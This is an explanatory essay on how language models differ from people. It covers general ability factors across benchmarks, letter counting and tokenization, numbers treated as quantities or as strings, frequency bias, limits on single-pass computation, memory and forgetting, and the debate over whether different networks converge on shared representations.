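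Several features of the study may have raised this figure. None of the tests measured spatial ability. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores contained little random error, and models don't get tired during a test. But when Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63, higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 found between the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are also similar to one another.

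Krakauer found an even stronger factor in a much smaller sample of 19 models that had taken the same five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The scores came from published reports, including evaluations by the research organisation Epoch AI. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Some of this reflects release dates, because later models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share fell to 77%. Ilić and Gignac used a different method, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

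The factor may be weakening. On four of the tests, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change. Some specialisation already existed beneath the general factor. Among models at the same overall level, those that did better on hard science questions tended to do worse on school arithmetic.

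It is also unclear whether the factor measures an ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that in studies like these it is largely a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separates size from ability fits the scores better and has no such dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of weights in a model. If the relationship were linear, size would explain only about 29% of the variance in the factor. However, the benefits of size diminished in larger models, so a linear estimate understates its effect, and the number of weights doesn't include the amount of training data.

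### Why this is not a scale shared with people

Even a perfect general factor among language models wouldn't show that people and models belong on the same scale. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a test of factual recall and 20, 30 and 40 on a test of handling objects. Three people score 20, 30 and 40 on recall and 60, 70 and 80 on handling objects. Within each group, the correlation between the tests is 1, and a single factor explains all the variance. Across all six, the correlation is about −0.63. The factor gives a ranking within each group, but whether the best model beats the best person depends on how much weight each test gets.

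Animal studies have the same limitation. Researchers have reported general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, but each factor ranks individuals within one species, so these factors don't show which species is more intelligent.

A general factor also misses whatever all members of a group have in common, because it describes only the differences between them. If every language model failed a task, their scores would all be the same and the task would contribute nothing to the factor. Likewise, a test of something that every healthy adult can do would contribute nothing to the human factor. Yet the abilities that matter most in comparing people with models are those that nearly all members of one group have and nearly all members of the other lack.

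The models in these studies are also similar to one another. Krakauer points out that most are transformers trained on overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers often try to improve their scores on well-known tests. These similarities could produce strong correlations between test scores that would not appear among other kinds of machines or among people. To find out whether one scale fits both people and machines, researchers would have to give people and varied machines the same wide range of tasks and check whether a single weighting of the tasks accounts for differences between the groups as well as within them.

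Language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A person's high score is evidence of other abilities, such as doing well in a job, because researchers have measured that connection in people. They would need to measure it in language models too before treating a model's score as the same kind of evidence.

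## Which limits of language models are lasting and which can be removed

A low score can mislead as easily as a high one. A person who can't count the Rs in "strawberry" probably can't read, but in 2024 chatbots that wrote fluent essays often answered two instead of three. Whether such a weakness will last depends on its cause. The cause may be the network's architecture (how its computations are arranged), its training, or its interface (how text gets in and out and what tools the network can use).

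### Letters hidden inside tokens

A language model receives each token as a number from a fixed list, not as letters. If the software that makes the tokens splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the network gets three numbers, and none of them shows how many Rs the word contains. The spelling isn't lost in the way that cone cells lose information about light, because each token stands for exactly one string of characters. The network can learn how its tokens are spelled, but only from the information about spelling in its training text.

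*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models count the characters in words. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that fit into one token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy.

Language models rarely did significantly worse on letter tasks with random strings than with English of the same lengths, which suggests that unfamiliar words are not the problem. Of 197 comparisons across several tasks, 172 showed no significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so each token hides less of the spelling.

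Skilled readers have a mild version of this problem. People asked to cross out every "t" on a page tend to miss the one in "the", because they read such a common word as a unit. They can find the missed letter by looking at the page again. A language model has no direct access to the letters inside a token, but it can write the word out with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token.

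Tokens are only part of the reason language models miscount letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with two to nine billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word. The models had to answer at once, and the correct answers were evenly split between one, two and three. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and some nearly always answered "1". Yet a simple classifier could read information about the correct count from the networks' early and middle layers. To find out why the models still answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues copied internal states from one run into another and measured how the answer changed. They found that some of the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count in favour of a more common answer. Better access to letters wouldn't by itself correct this.

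Developers can also train a model on the question people keep asking. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading chatbots could correctly count the Rs in "strawberry" by November 2025, but could still miscount when the word was misspelled with an extra R. The paper's few examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common these errors were.

A more thorough remedy is to replace tokens with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, and an English letter takes one byte. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted a model with seven billion weights to bytes, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The model's score on a test of spelling and letter manipulation rose from 56.9 to 78.6.

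Minixhofer and colleagues had added spelling exercises to Bolmo's training data, and these clearly mattered. Three earlier byte models, trained from scratch without these exercises, scored between 50.8 and 54.2, below the original token model. But when the researchers gave the token model the same extra training, it still did worse than the byte version, so access to the letters helped too.

Text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, so running a byte model takes more computation. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte models consistently struggle to match the training efficiency of token models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes the conversion of a larger model, with 27 billion weights. The converted model kept most of its abilities and got better at working with characters, but it ran more slowly. *Toppling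 the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) finds that pure byte models are the best at letter tasks, though still far from perfect.

Byte models also learn to group bytes into something like tokens, but they still have access to the individual letters. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), many bytes were almost perfectly predictable, and the hard predictions clustered near the boundaries of larger units. After "strawb", for instance, the next few letters are nearly certain.

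### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Digits cause a different problem, because the same digits can express a quantity or serve as a label. "911" might be the number of people in a crowd or the American emergency number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), which Griffiths co-wrote, tested whether language models distinguish the two uses. It had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

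The first, edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Changing 785 into 685 takes one replacement and changing it into 791 takes two, so 785 is closer to 685 as a string.

The numerical measure is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

For positive numbers, this is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It gives 1 − 685/785, or about 0.127, for 685 and 785, and 1 − 785/791, or about 0.008, for 785 and 791. As a quantity, 785 is about 17 times closer to 791 than to 685.

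The models' ratings blended numerical distance and edit distance. On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. Numbers with similar values often share digits, so these shares overlap, and the best evidence of blending is the 12 percentage points that edit distance adds to numerical distance. Telling the models that the numbers were integers reduced the share explained by edit distance alone to 16%.

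Marjieh and colleagues then gave the models a practical choice. A chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes at 685 and 791. On thousands of such problems with three-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8b picked the wrong tube 36.9% of the time, the larger Llama-3.1-70b 11.4%, and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

GPT-4o made by far the fewest mistakes of the three models, although its similarity ratings were much more string-like than those of Llama-3.1-70b. A model can evidently hold a mixed representation and still use the right part when the question makes clear which part that is.

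A likely cause of the blending is the training text, where digits serve both purposes. The way software splits up digits can't explain it, because every number from 0 to 999 was a single token in these models. The way the models represent numbers may also contribute. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like patterns in the vectors for numbers, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers puts 685 and 785 at the same point in its cycle.

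People also have shallow habits with digits. They tend to treat a price of 4.99 as noticeably lower than 5.00 because the first digit is different. But that habit would lead them to the right test tube, since 785 and 791 both start with 7, so the models' mistake is unfamiliar.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for uses such as search, still relate numbers more by their digits than by their values. Recent, larger models weren't reliably better. Unlike an embedding model, though, a chatbot can work out which numbers are closer by writing down that the differences are 100 and 6. Marjieh and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason in this way.

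### A bias towards likely answers

Training a network to predict text rewards it for preferring common words and numbers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this preference would persist even in tasks where frequency should not affect the answer, and they tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One task used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Well" becomes "Jryy". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In many of its errors, GPT-4 replaced an odd word with an ordinary one, such as changing "of their owl" to "of their own".

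GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3%. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, with 33% accuracy. When told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it never got the answer right.

In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in a string, but it also answered 30 for a string of 29 letters. The number 30 appears in text much more often than 29. For lists of up to 100 characters, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy correlated more with how often people write a number than with how large the number is.

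Bayes's rule shows how such a mistake can come from a reasonable way of guessing. Suppose the result of a rough count is twice as probable if there are 29 letters as if there are 30, but the number 30 is five times as common in text as 29. The odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of 30. If a careful count instead favours 29 by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 200 to 1 in favour of 29. The bias therefore matters less as the model gets better at counting, and it should almost disappear once the model can count reliably.

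Proofreaders make similar mistakes when they read the word they expect instead of the one on the page. McCoy and colleagues compare the models' errors to human traits that suited earlier conditions, such as a craving for sweet and fatty food, which was useful when such food was scarce.

Those results describe the models of 2023. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. On second-letter words, o1 scored 99.9%. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

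DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, showed a similar bias towards ordinary English. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it decoded a cipher correctly, but its reasoning contained repeated doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". When given a message to encode, it worked through the steps correctly but gave the wrong final answer.

The tests show that training for reasoning weakens the bias, but both models are now several generations old, so the tests don't show how much of it remains in the models of 2026. A short program avoids the problem because it moves each letter by 13 places however strange the message is, so McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run code.

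### Too many steps for one pass

Suppose cups labelled A to E stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, and then swapping those in positions 2 and 5 gives B E C D A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives E A C D B. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to work out the final arrangement. A person watching keeps one arrangement in mind and updates it after each swap, for as long as the game goes on.

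A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this. It passes the list of swaps through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at the same time. A longer list means more work within each layer but no extra layers. This design makes transformers fast to train, because many processors can share the work.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what such a network can compute by comparing it with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. For example, a majority vote of five people needs one gate that checks for at least three.

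TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve under two restrictions. The circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, so a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one pass.

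The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

TC⁰ isn't trivial, since it includes multiplication and sorting. Mathematicians know shallow circuits that track the swaps for rows of up to four cups, but nobody knows one for five. If one existed, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it and lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems as out of reach, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, but those results also depend on unproven assumptions of this sort.

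The limit also applies only to inputs that are long enough. One can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A network with several dozen layers might be deep enough for that, although training might never teach it this method. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular model must fail at 1,000 swaps. For some harder problems, though, nobody knows of a comparable shortcut.

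A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It can write down the arrangement of the cups after the first swap, read it back, apply the second swap and continue. Each new token gets another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Their follow-up, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proves that a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough for problems like tracking the cups. If the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a similarly limited number of steps.

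These theorems show that suitable steps exist, but not that a model will write them. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 swaps without a mistake. Writing more sometimes lowers accuracy. In *SyntaxBench*, one model recognised palindromes with 95.2% accuracy when it answered directly and 88.6% when it reasoned first.

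A word also conveys little of the internal state that produced it. Choosing one token from a list of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the state contains thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning feeds that state back into the network without turning it into a word. Hao and colleagues (2024) tried this with the small model GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model solved 97% of a set of logic problems, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its steps, but did worse on school mathematics, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

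In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a larger network that can run the same group of layers many times before it produces each word. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions. This is closer to how brains work, where signals can circulate for as long as a problem requires. Byte models get some of the same benefit by making several passes for every word, and *Byte Language Models* argues that this extra computation is useful.

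### A large memory that doesn't last

People can hold about four items in mind at once, according to a widely used estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, but an item can be large. The letters FBICIAIBM are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise the abbreviations and three to someone who does. This grouping serves roughly the same purpose in human memory as tokens do in a language model.

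A model's context window is the amount of text it can use at once. Several commercial models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A model can relate any word in that text to any later one, so it has much less need than a person to compress what it reads. Griffiths thinks the need to compress information is one of the pressures that shaped human thought.

Having text in the context window doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, although the documents fitted easily into its window. A person could do this by tedious counting, and a computer program could do it instantly.

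Long contexts also require a lot of computation and memory. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Patel calculated that Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Other architectures save space by compressing earlier text, but they may lose a detail that matters later.

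A conversation doesn't change a language model's weights. The closest human case may be Henry Molaison, who could talk normally after brain surgery in 1953 but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Many chatbots make up for this by saving notes and adding them to later conversations. This works well for a user's name or the state of a project, but less well for skills, for the same reason that reading notes on the violin doesn't replace practice.

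Companies could continue to train a model while people use it, but training on new material often damages old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. The conversions to bytes are examples. Bolmo's mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 48.9, and Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of its remaining losses to further training in general rather than to the bytes. The model in *One Byte, One Token* became better at manipulating characters but lost some of its knowledge of them.

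Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced how much a model forgets when it learns new facts by changing only a small part of the network. When they trained a model on new facts in the ordinary way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. They then stored knowledge in a large table of memory entries and updated only the entries most specific to the new facts. The model learned as much, and its score on the older questions fell by 11%.

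*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own study material from a passage and then trains on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without the passage in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Over a series of such updates, however, it gradually lost what it had learned earlier.

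People forget things too, but learning to cook doesn't normally make someone worse at reading. An influential theory is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns from them slowly alongside older memories. Engineers do something similar when they mix old training examples with new ones. This reduces forgetting, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again.

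Language models don't learn separately from each user, partly for business reasons. A company that serves one set of weights to millions of people can test it once and run it cheaply. If every user's copy learned separately, the company would have to store all the copies and watch for any that learned something harmful.

### Whether the remedies make machines more human

The limit on computation in a single pass follows from the architecture. A larger transformer with better data would still have a fixed number of layers, so if the usual assumptions are right, it still couldn't solve some long problems in one pass. The computing resources needed for a long context also depend on the architecture. The bias towards likely answers comes from training, as does most of the confusion between numbers and strings. The interface is the main reason letters are hidden from the model, though Datta and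 colleagues' results suggest that training makes the resulting errors worse. Companies choose to keep the weights fixed when they run a model, and they have good reason to do so as long as further training causes forgetting.

Most of the remedies let a model do something it couldn't do before, but require more computation or time. Bytes reveal the letters but make the text four times as long. Written steps allow longer calculations but take time and provide more chances for error. In the terms used earlier, a representational limit becomes a resource constraint, as it does for a person with pencil and paper. A model with these remedies would therefore spend longer on harder problems, as people do. It would probably also make fewer of the mistakes that people find strangest, such as miscounting the letters in a short word.

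In other respects, removing these limits would make language models less like people. A model that used a program to count would be exact, whereas people lose count when their attention wanders. A longer context would enlarge a working memory that already holds far more than a person's. Continual learning would give each copy its own history, as a person has, but engineers could still merge what several copies had learned or restore a copy to its state a week earlier.

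## Whether different AI models come to represent the world in the same way

Two models that make the same mistakes with letters and numbers could still encode words and pictures quite differently. Huh and colleagues expect large, broadly trained networks to encode them in increasingly similar ways. Their 2024 evidence was a trend across several dozen networks. In 2026, four groups re-examined that evidence and reached different conclusions, largely because they measured similarity differently.

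### Comparing networks with different coordinates

One network may describe a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, so instead of comparing the numbers directly, researchers give both networks the same items and compare which ones each network represents as similar. To compare a vision network with a language model, they give pictures to the vision network and the pictures' captions to the language model.

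Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares lists of neighbours. For each of n items, researchers find the k closest other items in each network. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, the score is

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of items in both sets and the sum runs over all n items. An invented example with five items and k = 2 shows how this works. The vision network puts a canoe near a violin and a cello, because all three are curved and wooden. The language model puts it near a shark and a dolphin, because their captions all mention water.

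| Item | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | cello, canoe | cello, dolphin | 1 |
| Cello | violin, canoe | violin, dolphin | 1 |
| Canoe | cello, violin | shark, dolphin | 0 |
| Shark | dolphin, canoe | dolphin, canoe | 2 |
| Dolphin | shark, canoe | shark, canoe | 2 |

Six of the ten neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.6. But two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains half of the four other items. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours per item and n items. With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, it is just under 0.01.

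Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, however far apart. Researchers make a table of the inner products between all the items in each network, then adjust the entries so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the adjusted tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum taken over all entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. CKA is stricter than neighbour overlap. If one network stretched long distances more than short ones, every item could keep the same neighbours, for an overlap of 1, while CKA fell below 1.

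Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They switched to neighbour overlap, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how similarly a network represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### The measurements of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks by looking at the ten nearest neighbours each network gave to each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also measured how many of 19 picture-classification tasks each network could do well. The networks that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another than the weaker networks did. Sixty of the 78 used one of two sizes of the ResNet design and were trained by similar methods, which may account for some of the resemblance. However, they were trained on dozens of different collections of pictures, some of them synthetic.

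Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Language models that matched more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

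The overlap rose to only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. That is about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference between the models. Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and more detailed captions raised the scores.

The match was more striking for colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and 20 colour words by their vectors in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. But cameras record red, green and blue values chosen to suit human eyes, and the colour words are human categories, so human vision had influenced both sources before any network learned from them.

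Model stitching, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another through a simple trained layer, provides another kind of evidence. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear layer between a vision network and a language model was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. This shows that one representation is easy to translate into the other, at least for those tasks, but translation can also work between systems that organise the same information differently.

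### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can appear more alike even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses for each item. Random vectors with many values are almost perpendicular to one another, so each item has a large inner product with itself and a relatively small one with every other item. Two unrelated wide networks therefore produce nearly the same table of inner products, so their CKA similarity score is high.

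Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n when the width d is much smaller than the number of items n. For pure noise of any width, it is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is about 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. The values in a trained network tend to vary together, which lowers the chance level, but wider networks can still score higher by chance. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

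Greater depth also tends to raise similarity scores by chance when researchers keep only the best match between layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, while a 12-layer network and a 48-layer network have 576. The best of 576 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the wrong pictures, keep the same wrong order in every layer, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about one shuffled score in twenty exceeds. The corrected score is

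calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.14, so it hardly changes.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely similarity followed the language models' ability. For raw CKA, the correlation was 0.86, a much clearer trend than Huh and colleagues had seen. After calibration, the correlation for CKA fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise treats the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

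The networks didn't agree on distances even between neighbouring items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near one another. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on which items are neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so their results weaken the evidence for global convergence without ruling it out.

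### Agreement on categories but not on details

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If a collection contains only a few cars, a vision network and a language model may both pick the same one as the closest match for a red sports car. In a collection of millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car, so their choices no longer match, though both are sensible.

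Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.135 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items and 0.008 on a set of 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement was still possible on larger sets. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of network therefore agree to some extent on which items are broadly related, but hardly at all on which are most alike.

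An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the overlap expected by chance, which would be less than one in a million for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

Short captions might have caused the disagreement, so Koepke and colleagues also used computer-written descriptions of up to 500 words. They measured agreement by ranking all pairs of pictures by distance in each network and correlating the two rankings. Agreement rose with longer descriptions, then levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language networks was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision networks. On CKA, a measure that depends mostly on a few broad distinctions, it was 83 to 92%. Missing information therefore explains some of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

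Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the trend of 2024 had continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the stronger recent models scored higher but were no more similar to the vision networks. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The newest vision network in the test was not varied along with the language models, so similarity might still rise further if both kinds improved together.

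### Links and lengths

Gröger and colleagues had compared local neighbours with global distances, so both the scale and the type of structure changed at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by measuring relational structure (which items are linked) and the lengths of the links, each both locally and across the whole collection.

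Their global measure uses minimum spanning trees, which join all the items without loops, using the smallest possible total length of links. Five items need four links. In the earlier example, suppose the picture tree links violin to cello, cello to canoe, canoe to shark and shark to dolphin. The caption tree links violin to cello, cello to dolphin, dolphin to shark and dolphin to canoe. Two of the four links match, so the overlap is 0.5.

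Across the 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size and closely followed neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well its lengths agreed. If r is the ratio of the longer length to the shorter, after adjusting for the overall scale of each network, the weight is

w = exp(−(ln r)/τ)

and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and nearly zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%.

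Some of this drop is automatic, because a stricter test can only lower the score. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on links both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

### A lattice of criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances. They must then agree on how each item ranks the others by distance, and therefore on each item's ten nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse. Spanning trees form a separate branch, since matching trees don't guarantee matching neighbours, or vice versa. Together, the tests form a lattice, a partial ordering in which some tests are stronger than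 others and some can't be ranked against each other.

Huh and colleagues' theory predicts agreement on all distances, which is the strongest test in this ordering. Their main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is close to the weakest. The first part of Shi and colleagues' Lattice Representation Hypothesis holds that when two networks pass a test, they share whatever that test detects. This is more a way of organising evidence than a prediction about future models.

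Their reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns calibration. The threshold for the best pair of layers tends to follow the highest chance level among all the pairs, which may belong to a different pair from the one with the best real score. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so calibration alone turns the rising trend into a falling one.

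In the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 afterwards. But there were only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and three models fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. Calibration also removed most of the trend in two other families. In a fourth, Pythia, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, though Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 0.10. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

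Huh and colleagues capped extreme values in the networks' vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ language models and compared middle layers, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation between neighbour overlap and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92. This result concerns one family of models, but it is awkward for both sides because it means that even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on a routine choice in preparing the data.

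Shi and colleagues also question whether tree overlap measures global agreement. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these local links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language trees shared. In the five-item example, both shared links are of this kind. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but there was no established trend with size. The evidence for global agreement from You and colleagues is therefore weaker than the tree measure suggests.

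In a reply to Koepke and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. They attribute at least part of the fall to the ten nearest neighbours covering a smaller region of a larger collection. That explains why scores from collections of different sizes aren't comparable, but Koepke and colleagues' main point was that the networks disagree within these smaller regions. Both studies found steadier overlap when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

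Stretching can't explain the disagreement over distances either. Two networks could put all pairs in the same order, from closest to farthest, and differ only in how far apart they place them. Shi and colleagues tested for this by fitting increasingly flexible curves between the distances in vision and language models. Beyond a simple change of scale and starting point, the curves explained at most about 0.1 percent of the difference, so the models do order some pairs differently.

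### Agreement and reality

Even near-perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they represent reality as it is. If photographs and descriptions of cows usually include grass, two networks may both place cows close to meadows, and their agreement would then reflect the habits of photographers and writers as much as it reflects cows. Shuffling the pictures and captions as a control doesn't rule out this kind of agreement, because the agreement depends on the real pairings.

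Landau and Keren warn that some agreement between networks may come from spurious correlations, which become more common as the number of possible correlations grows. Calibration can correct for accidental matches between unrelated items, but not for misleading patterns that both networks learned from their data. They suggest that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to cover how networks use their representations in active tasks. For example, sending a robot to look for cows in a barn would soon show whether it had confused cows with grass.

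*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, because Huh and colleagues don't explain what it would mean for a network to know the probabilities behind events. Their more modest claim, that networks learn similar statistics from their observations, doesn't require this explanation, but it leaves open whether a machine that learned from very different observations would represent the world in the same way.

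### Shared data and shared design

Networks might also represent the world similarly because people built them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design and that training drives models apart. But untrained networks can also preserve similarities in their inputs, such as words that two sentences share. Raw CKA can also be high by chance, so calibrated scores would make the comparison more convincing.

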